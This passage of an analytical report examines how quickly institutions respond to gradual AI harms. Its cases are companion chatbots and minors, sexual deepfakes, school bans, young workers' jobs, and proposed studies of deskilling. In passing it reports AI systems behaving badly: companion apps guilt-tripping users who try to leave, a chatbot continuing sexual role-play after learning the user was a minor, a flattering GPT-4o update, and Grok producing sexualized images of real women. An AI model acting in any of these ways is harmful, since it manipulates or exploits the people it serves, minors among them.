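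#### Where the young users went

The limit was easy to get around. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of Character.AI, notes that anyone can sign up with a false age. The Kentucky Attorney General, who has sued the company, also alleges that it has no effective age checks.

Other young users moved to smaller services. For *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism spoke to four developers, some of whom had recruited users directly from Character.AI's forums. One gained his first 10,000 users by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers, and his platform now has about 100,000. Another could read every private conversation on his site, although it told users that their chats were encrypted. Many such sites check age only by asking users to tick a box.

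The age limit may therefore have reduced harm on one platform and increased it on others with weaker safeguards. Nobody has counted how many users moved, so total harm could have risen or fallen. Surveys don't resolve this. A spring 2025 survey cited in *AI as Entertainment* (2026) found that 73 percent of American teenagers had used AI companions. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that 77 percent had used AI in their free time, but that figure includes ordinary chatbots, so the two do not show a trend.

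It is also unclear how much harm companion chatbots do to the average young user. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17. Those who turned to AI when distressed reported worse mental health and more suicidal thoughts, but the researchers could not tell whether the chatbots had made these students worse or unhappy students were more likely to seek out chatbots.

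#### Laws that followed deaths

Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the laws are already in effect in New York, California and Hawaii, and those in the other nine states take effect in 2027. The laws differ, but they commonly require providers to tell users that they are talking to AI, protect minors and respond to users in crisis. Lawmakers had heard from the parents of teenagers who killed themselves, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026).

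California's law took effect less than 15 months after Garcia sued, while regulating asbestos and leaded petrol took decades. Supporters of the adaptation view can fairly point out that legislators did not wait for scientists to agree on the cause.

Supporters of the bias view can point to chatbot dependence, which grows slowly, profits companies and is mostly left alone by the law. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six popular companion apps and found that 37.4 percent of the apps' replies used some form of emotional manipulation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that manipulative or addictive design is not illegal under Britain's online safety law. In a 2025 survey, 17 percent of British 18- to 24-year-olds said they had felt dependent on an AI companion.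 California has a mild remedy, requiring companies to remind minors every three hours to take a break.

Industry pressure may weaken the laws further. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word the rules to exempt some of their key products.

Some critics worry that policymakers will overreact. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns against "moral panic" and counts nearly 100 state bills, many of which copy age checks and bans that Ambrose considers ineffective on social media. Young users' accounts give this some support. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some describe losing something that had helped them cope. They accepted limits on sexual material but wanted time to adjust and other sources of support. Yet the same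 study includes a user whose chatbot continued a sexual role-play after learning that the user was underage.

The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) from JCOTS, a Virginia legislative commission, recommends that lawmakers gather better evidence and review the effects of chatbot laws after passing them, which is a sensible way to handle this disagreement. Until somebody does so, the number of laws measures how much governments have responded but doesn't show how much the response has helped.

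#### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's bankruptcy, filed on 12 October 2026, is weak evidence that lawsuits correct harm. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, according to the company's filings, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs. The service will also probably survive, because a buyer has bid over $32 million and plans to keep it running if a court approves the sale.

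The sale did produce one quick change. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the proposed terms put no limits on how a buyer could use people's private conversations. On 24 November, California announced that 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. Eight days later, the company said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. The attorneys general had a specific proposal to oppose, a court to oppose it in and a deadline, while people who worry about growing dependence on chatbots have none of these.

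### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show real people naked or having sex. They should be easier to correct than fading skills, because each has an identifiable victim who can point to the image. The response still took years. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace reported that 96 percent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornographic. Virginia outlawed sharing such material that year, but the United States had no federal law against it until the Take It Down Act of May 2025.

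Congress passed the Act after fake images of Taylor Swift spread across social media and teenage victims campaigned for a law. Platforms had a year to set up a removal system, and they must now take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. If a platform misses the deadline, victims can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as the agency's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026, according to Newsroom America. The Justice Department has gone further by seizing websites, as TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June.

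Almost seven years passed between Deeptrace's report and the federal duty to remove images, during which the tools improved greatly. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. After an international outcry, xAI restricted the feature within weeks. As with GPT-4o, a scandal led to a quick change in one product, while the broader problem had been growing for years.

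Nobody has shown that sexual deepfakes have become less common since the Act. The number of complaints would be a poor measure, because it could rise as victims learn where to complain. Removing an image limits how many people see it but doesn't prevent anyone from making another. Minnesota has gone further and banned the tools themselves. xAI has sued to block the law, and Masnick, who writes for the technology site Techdirt, thinks it is far too broad to be constitutional.

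This case gives limited support to either view. The harm was not too gradual to notice, so the delay is hard to blame on a bias in perception. The delay is at least as much a problem for people who expect institutions to respond once they have clear evidence.

### AI in schools

School districts restricted ChatGPT before anyone had good evidence that it harmed learning. Los Angeles blocked it in December 2022, and New York followed in January 2023, about five weeks after its release. New York lifted its ban that May. In July 2024, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues released stronger evidence from an experiment in Turkey, where students who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam.

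Both districts returned to restrictions in September 2026, 26 months after that evidence appeared. New York banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*.

No single death or scandal seems to have prompted these bans, which makes them the best example so far of institutions responding to a gradual AI harm without a shock. They also conflict with the idea that people worry about a technology only while it is new, since the districts relaxed their rules in 2023 and tightened them once AI was familiar. But the same districts imposed the first bans on little evidence, so the second round may reflect general unease as much as learning from research.

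Few studies so far can show how AI affects learning. In November 2026, Education Week described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, about 3 percent, could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A complete ban stops both uses at school but not at home, where many students use AI. The bans are too recent for anyone to know whether they will improve learning.

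### Young workers and a disputed harm

Researchers still disagree about whether AI has caused a harm to employment that needs correcting. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to that of young workers in other jobs. In a follow-up a year later, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they put the gap at 19 percent.

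A relative gap does not show how many jobs have disappeared. If employment in both groups started at 100 and the less exposed jobs stayed there, a 19 percent gap would put the exposed jobs at 81, a loss of 19 percent. If the less exposed jobs grew to 115, the same gap would put the exposed jobs at about 93, a loss of about 7 percent.

The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total employment. These results are compatible, because a change in hiring takes time to affect the size of a workforce. Suppose an insurer has 100 staff, and ten leave and ten join each year. If it hires only seven, a young applicant's chance of being hired falls by 30 percent, but the staff shrinks by only 3 percent in the first year, which could easily be mistaken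 for normal variation.

Statistics Canada's findings are harder to reconcile with the American ones. According to a November 2026 report by Head Topics, the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other general cause. Interest rates began rising sharply in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so timing alone cannot separate the effects of AI from those of higher rates. The Stanford researchers tried to separate them by comparing workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firms, where a general slowdown should affect both groups. But employers might still cut exposed junior jobs first for reasons unrelated to AI.

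The overall employment figures fit the adaptation view well. There has been no mass displacement, and young people who cannot enter one occupation may find another. The bias view is about the young people missing from the first occupation, who might have become its experts. The insurer that dismissed its trainees also had a nearly full staff and no complaints for years, while it was losing its future experts. Present data cannot show whether the same loss is happening now, because that depends on how much today's young workers will know in ten years.

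So far the political response has mostly been about measurement. In November 2025, two US senators proposed requiring companies to report the layoffs they make and the positions they decide not to fill because of AI. The count of unfilled positions may be more useful, because the evidence of harm is strongest for young people trying to get hired.

### Responses with and without a shock

The *response lag* ends only when a response reduces the harm, so among these cases only the GPT-4o update has a complete lag. For the others, the time to the first substantial response is the minimum length of the lag.

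| Case | Good evidence of harm | First substantial response | Time between them | Dramatic event first? | Has the harm fallen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | April 2025 | April 2025 | About 2 days | Yes, a public product failure | Yes, back to its earlier level |
| Companion chatbots and minors | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months | Yes, deaths | Not shown |
| Sexual deepfakes (US federal action) | 2019 | May 2025 | Over 5 years | Yes, widely reported victims | Not shown |
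| AI in schools | July 2024 | September 2026 | 26 months | No obvious one | Too early to tell |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | August 2025, still disputed | No remedy yet | At least 15 months | No | No, the measured gap has grown |

Only one response clearly worked, and it reversed one company's recent change to one product. Three of the five cases involved a dramatic event. We would expect people to respond to a child's death or a public scandal whichever view is right, so these three cases are weak evidence that societies correct slow harms.

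If harms are addressed only after a shock, the response would be slowest for harms that rarely cause one. A harm with a 50 percent chance each year of producing a case that gets national attention would take two years on average to produce one, while a harm with a 2 percent chance would take 50 years. Companion chatbots are probably closer to the first figure, and fading professional judgment may be closer to the second. The school bans show that a shock isn't always necessary, but school districts have unusually direct control over their classrooms, and no institution has similar control over an entire profession.

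None of the cases clearly shows normalization. AI has become routine for the young. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that 47 percent of American teenagers use it at least weekly in their free time, though only 11 percent of those who have used it enjoy it "a lot". But a Drexel University study (2026) suggests that teenagers worry that their attachments to chatbots are becoming unhealthy. Masnick thinks that social disapproval of deepfakes is still catching up with the technology, which would make people less tolerant of the harm over time.

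Everyday flattery is a more plausible example of a harm that people have grown used to, because it continues at a level that few complain about. But participants in Cheng's experiments rated flattering answers as better than more critical ones. Most users may never have objected to mild flattery, in which case they did not have to grow used to it.

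## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Most of the evidence so far, like users' silence about flattery, fits both the bias view and the adaptation view, because researchers collected it to answer other questions. Five kinds of study could separate the two more clearly. Researchers have done parts of each, though rarely on AI.

| Test | Bias view predicts | Adaptation view predicts | Against the bias view | Against the adaptation view |
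|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe one harm as sudden or gradual | Less concern about the gradual version, even if nobody can correct it | Less concern only while correction is possible | The gap closes when correction is impossible | The gap stays |
| Ask how soon correction will come | People expect it much too soon | People are about right | Guesses match real lags or exceed them | Guesses fall far short |
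| Track noticing and harm for years | Only noticing fades | Both fade | The harm shrinks too | The harm stays or grows |
| Take AI away | People overrate their unaided skill | Skill soon returns | People know what they have lost | Little returns after months |
| Compare growth with lag | Slow responses, even to fast-growing harms | Faster responses to faster growth | Lags shorten as growth speeds up | Harms multiply before anyone responds |

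### One harm described in two ways

None of the opinion surveys asked about the same harm happening quickly and slowly, but an experiment could. Participants would read about 100 doctors who lose the ability to diagnose a disease without AI. Some would read that all 100 lost it in the same month, and others that ten lost it each year for ten years. Half of each group would also read that a short course restores the skill, and the other half would read that nothing can restore it.

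The timing of the sudden loss matters because, as Bodemer and colleagues showed, losses of equal size can do unequal damage. If all 100 doctors suddenly lost the skill at the start of the ten years and nothing could restore it, patients would go without 1,000 doctor-years of it. With the gradual loss, they would go without only about 500, since each doctor would lack the skill for five years on average. The totals would be equal if the sudden loss came in the middle of the decade.

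Suppose people rate their concern about losing a skill out of 10. When a course can restore the skill, they give a sudden loss 7 and a gradual loss 5. If both ratings rise to 9 when nothing can restore it, they were less concerned about the gradual loss because they expected a remedy, as the adaptation view holds. If the rating for the sudden loss rises to 9 but the rating for the gradual loss stays at 5, its slow pace made them less concerned, as the bias view holds. Ratings of 9 and 7 would mean that people consider the chance of correction but still underrate slow harms.

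The closest existing experiment is about climate change. Formanski, Pein and colleagues (2022), in *Tipping points ahead?*, told some participants that unchecked emissions would warm the planet steadily, and others that they would cause abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds. Participants took in the message, since the second group thought abrupt changes more likely than the first group did. Yet the two groups rated the risk of climate change almost identically, at 5.64 and 5.67 out of 7, and offered to donate similar amounts of a possible €50 prize to environmental organizations.

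This is some evidence against the idea that people worry less about a harm merely because someone describes it as gradual. But most of the 381 participants were in their twenties and already very concerned about the climate, and the messages did not hold the total damage equal. Formanski and colleagues measured but did not vary how controllable people thought the consequences were, so the experiment doesn't test the adaptation view's main prediction.

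A Norwegian experiment comes a little closer, because it concerned climate tipping points, which are hard to reverse as well as abrupt. In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) found that information about tipping points raised concern only slightly more than general information about climate change. If people worried mainly about whether a harm could be undone, one would expect a larger effect. But only 13 percent of the participants had good knowledge of tipping points, and a short text may not have convinced the rest that the damage would last.

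Herbert, Notebaert and colleagues (2019) varied how controllable a danger was to study whether this affects the attention people pay to warnings (*The effect of varying danger controllability on attention to threat messages*). Nobody seems to have varied both controllability and the speed of an AI harm in the same study.

Even a perfect version of the experiment would leave part of the bias view untested, because participants read a description of how large the harm is. The claims handler gets no such description. People might judge a slow harm well when they read about it and still fail to notice it at work.

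### Expected and actual response times

On the adaptation view, people are calm because they expect harms to be corrected, so researchers should ask them how soon they expect that to happen. One question might be, "If doctors' unaided detection of a disease falls by a fifth, how many years will it take to recover?" Researchers could then compare the answers with measurements of how long correction takes.

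Researchers could run part of this test now by asking people to guess how long the United States took to ban leaded petrol after the 1965 evidence of its harm. It took 31 years. If most people guess five, their confidence that harms will be corrected is based on a mistaken idea of the past.

A panel suited to gathering future evidence already exists. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year project that collects forecasts from AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records. The project's closest question to this report's is when the United States, Britain or the European Union will stop or limit the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2028, 50 percent by 2030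 and 75 percent by 2034.

Two days after that survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count under the survey's definition of a response, because the company had already released the models. A question about slow harms would need an equally exact definition, preferably one that requires the harm to decrease. Otherwise, a new law that nobody enforces could count as a correction.

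In the same survey, the public gave a 35 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent for experts and 70 percent for superforecasters. The public was therefore much less worried than either group about a conspicuous disaster, the kind of harm that should alarm people most if the bias view is right. If the public is also calmer than experts about slow harms, slowness may not be the reason. A better test would be to ask the public and experts about both kinds of harm and see whether the gap is wider for the slow ones.

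Measuring the real lags is difficult because people have not yet corrected some harms. Suppose that people have corrected four out of ten harms, after one, two, three and four years, and that the other six remain uncorrected after ten. The completed lags average 2.5 years, so someone who expected three years looks slightly pessimistic. But six of the ten harms have already lasted more than three times as long as that person expected. Researchers therefore have to include harms that are still uncorrected, such as the disputed loss of jobs for young workers.

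### Noticing and harm over several years

Moore and colleagues compared people's remarks about the weather with their mood, and long-term tracking of AI harms could follow that model. Besides adaptation and normalization, it could show that people keep worrying after a harm has shrunk, or that they notice a growing harm but can't stop it.

Studies of AI usually contain only half of the necessary data. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (Gerard, Macleod and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at Ulster University every February from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that students had quickly come to see AI as normal, while teaching staff remained concerned about cheating and critical thinking.

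Although AI had become routine for the students, they apparently had not grown used to its possible harms. Between 2025 and 2026, their agreement that universities should restrict students' use of AI for coursework rose by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and their agreement that AI has value in education fell by a similar amount. Gerard and colleagues recruited a new sample each year and did not measure learning, so the surveys cannot show whether a harm was growing. The university could check this by having each year's students write the same short essay in a room without AI.

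*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) collected more of the data the test requires. It surveyed people three times, asking about their dependence on AI each time and about its perceived negative effects in the last two surveys. The published analysis leaves out the answers about negative effects, but comparing them with the dependence scores would show whether people who became more dependent also saw more harm. However, dependence was self-reported, so people who failed to notice their own dependence might score low on both measures.

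Objective tests avoid that problem if people take them without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people consistently did better with AI than they did later on their own. An insurer that checked only its handlers' AI-assisted decisions would likewise overestimate their unaided judgment, and might record an improvement while that judgment declined.

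*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tested how accurately people judged news over four weeks. They were more accurate while an AI system was helping them, but their accuracy on new items immediately afterwards, without help, fell from week to week. Also asking them "How many of these do you think you got right?" would show whether they noticed the decline. If their accuracy fell but their estimates did not, that would suggest they hadn't noticed.

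### Taking AI away

Researchers can take AI away from participants and measure how much of a lost skill returns. Quick recovery would justify some calm, but it would not by itself show that people had judged the risk correctly, so researchers should also ask participants beforehand to predict their scores without AI.

The best evidence on recovery comes from medicine. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 bowel examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

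| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. This seems to conflict with the Polish study, in which doctors' unaided detection rate fell by six percentage points. However, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the Polish data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

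Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The loss may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI, which would favour the adaptation view. But the Norwegian trial included no unaided examinations during the AI phase, so it could not detect a temporary loss. The experienced doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

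A trial could settle the matter by switching AI off for randomly chosen patients throughout, then removing it completely and continuing to measure for several months. Most other experiments, including those by Liu and colleagues, test people immediately after removing AI, which is too soon to show whether they recover.

An immediate test can also miss a harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that people who had used AI did no worse without it, and that those with less education did slightly better. But the questions they answered without AI were about the problem they had just worked on, so they could draw on what the AI had told them. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether people can still check claims for themselves, concludes that no existing study can substitute for a delayed test without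 AI.

Researchers can keep ordinary users away from AI for long enough to run a randomized experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked more than 30 assistants on the participants' browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the experiment, when people could use AI again, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations.

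The result matters here because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company, so few would have had an obvious reason to connect it with loneliness. During the break, some asked friends or colleagues the questions they would otherwise have asked AI. The effect was larger among people who had had an account for longer, which we would expect if the harm builds up, though long-standing users may differ from newer ones in other ways.

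Zhao and colleagues did not test skills, but a repeat of their experiment could include an unaided writing or reasoning test before the break from AI, on its first day, at its end and a month later. The repeat could still miss the most dependent users, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week and those users may refuse.

### Growth and lag

Whether a response comes in time depends on how much the harm grows while people wait. If a harm doubles at a steady rate,

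harm at the time of response = starting harm × 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

During a ten-year lag after the first good evidence appears, a harm that doubles every ten years grows to twice its initial size, while one that doubles every two years grows to 32 times its initial size.

| Doubling time | Response after 2 years | Response after 10 years | Response after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 times | 2 times | 8 times |
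| 5 years | 1.3 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 2 years | 2 times | 32 times | 32,768 times |

The time available to respond also depends on how large the harm already is. Suppose a society can bear a harm up to ten times its present size. It then has about 3.3 doubling times to respond, which is 33 years for the slowest harm in the table and just under seven for the fastest. A ten-year lag would be acceptable for the slowest harm but too long for the fastest. If the harm is already half as large as the society can bear, only one doubling is left, and a ten-year lag is barely short enough even for the slowest harm.

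The answer also depends on *reversibility*. If a harm has grown to 32 times its starting size, a response that undoes 90 percent of the damage would shrink it to 3.2 times that size, while one that only stops further growth would leave it at 32 times.

Reported cybercrime shows how sensitive the result is to the growth rate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, doubling in about three years. At that rate, losses would grow tenfold during a ten-year lag. But experts expected growth to slow. If AI progress is slow, their median forecasts rise from $25 billion in 2026 to $46 billion in 2031. Losses would then double every 5.7 years and grow only 3.4-fold during a ten-year lag. If progress is rapid, their forecasts imply that losses would double every 4.3 years and grow fivefold over the same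 lag. All these figures depend on how many victims report their losses, and AI is only one cause of the losses.

The growth rate of AI's abilities should not be used as the growth rate of a harm. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, and a harm that grew at that rate would be about ten billion times larger after ten years. No harm can grow that much, because there is a limited number of people or amount of money it can affect. If one doctor in 50 has lost a skill, the number who have lost it can grow at most 50-fold. The formula is therefore useful for the early part of a harm's growth, and anyone who uses it should state the harm's upper limit.

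The two views also differ on whether institutions respond sooner to harms that grow faster. If institutions always respond within one doubling time, every harm will at most double before they act. Fast-growing harms from AI would then be no more dangerous in this respect than slow-growing harms from asbestos. Researchers could check this by listing many harms, including uncorrected ones, and comparing the response lags with the doubling times. Experts in the LEAP survey doubted that institutions would keep pace. Optimists and pessimists alike wrote that faster progress raises risk by leaving less time to adapt.

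### Calm individuals and watchful institutions

These tests could have opposite results for individuals and institutions. A doctor who used to find growths in 28 out of 100 patients and now finds them in 22 will have trouble noticing the decline, because the number typically varies by about 4.5 in either direction by chance. In a registry of 5,000 similar examinations, the same decline means 300 fewer patients with growths found, while the typical chance variation is only about 32. An institution with such a registry can therefore detect a decline that even a careful doctor couldn't be sure of from memory.

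Norway has such a registry, called Gastronet, and the trial there used its data. A registry can reveal harm even if no doctor is worried. Doctors could therefore fail every test of whether they notice the harm while hospitals corrected it quickly. Both views would then be partly right, the bias view about the doctors and the adaptation view about the health service.

Individuals can also notice a possible harm before their institution has an adequate response to it. Teaching staff at Ulster stayed worried about AI for three years while, according to Gerard and colleagues, policy struggled to keep up with what students were doing.

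An experiment on individual judgment cannot refute the claim that institutions adapt, and a success such as the removal of a carcinogen from bacon cannot show that ordinary people judge slow harms well. Researchers could test the connection between the two by comparing how long institutions take to respond to harms that the public ranks high and to harms that it ignores. Where a registry or inspector exists, similar response times would mean that public calm does little damage, while much slower responses to the ignored harms would mean that institutions still depend on public alarm. Moore and colleagues cite earlier research indicating that policy tends to advance when public attention is focused on a problem, which points towards the second possibility.

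### Tests that finish too late

Some of these studies would finish too late to guide a response to the harm. If a harm doubles every two years, it will be 5.7 times as large when a five-year panel ends. The Norwegian trial, which tested a single, fairly simple AI device, began collecting data in November 2021 and was published in June 2026. Researchers can't measure a response lag until the response has happened, so they can use that test to assess old harms but not to warn about a new one in time.

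Waiting can also leave researchers without the comparison they need. Once almost everyone in a profession uses AI, researchers will struggle to find a similar group that doesn't. And taking AI away from people who trained with it from the start cannot restore skills they never learned. Only older records would show what people could do before AI.

Hospitals and insurers could reduce both problems by testing a sample of unaided work now and deciding in advance how large a decline would make them act. For one doctor with 100 patients, a fall of three percentage points would be too small to act on, because it would often happen by chance. In a registry of 5,000 examinations, the same fall would almost never happen by chance, so the hospitals could restart unaided practice while researchers were still finding out why the rate had fallen.
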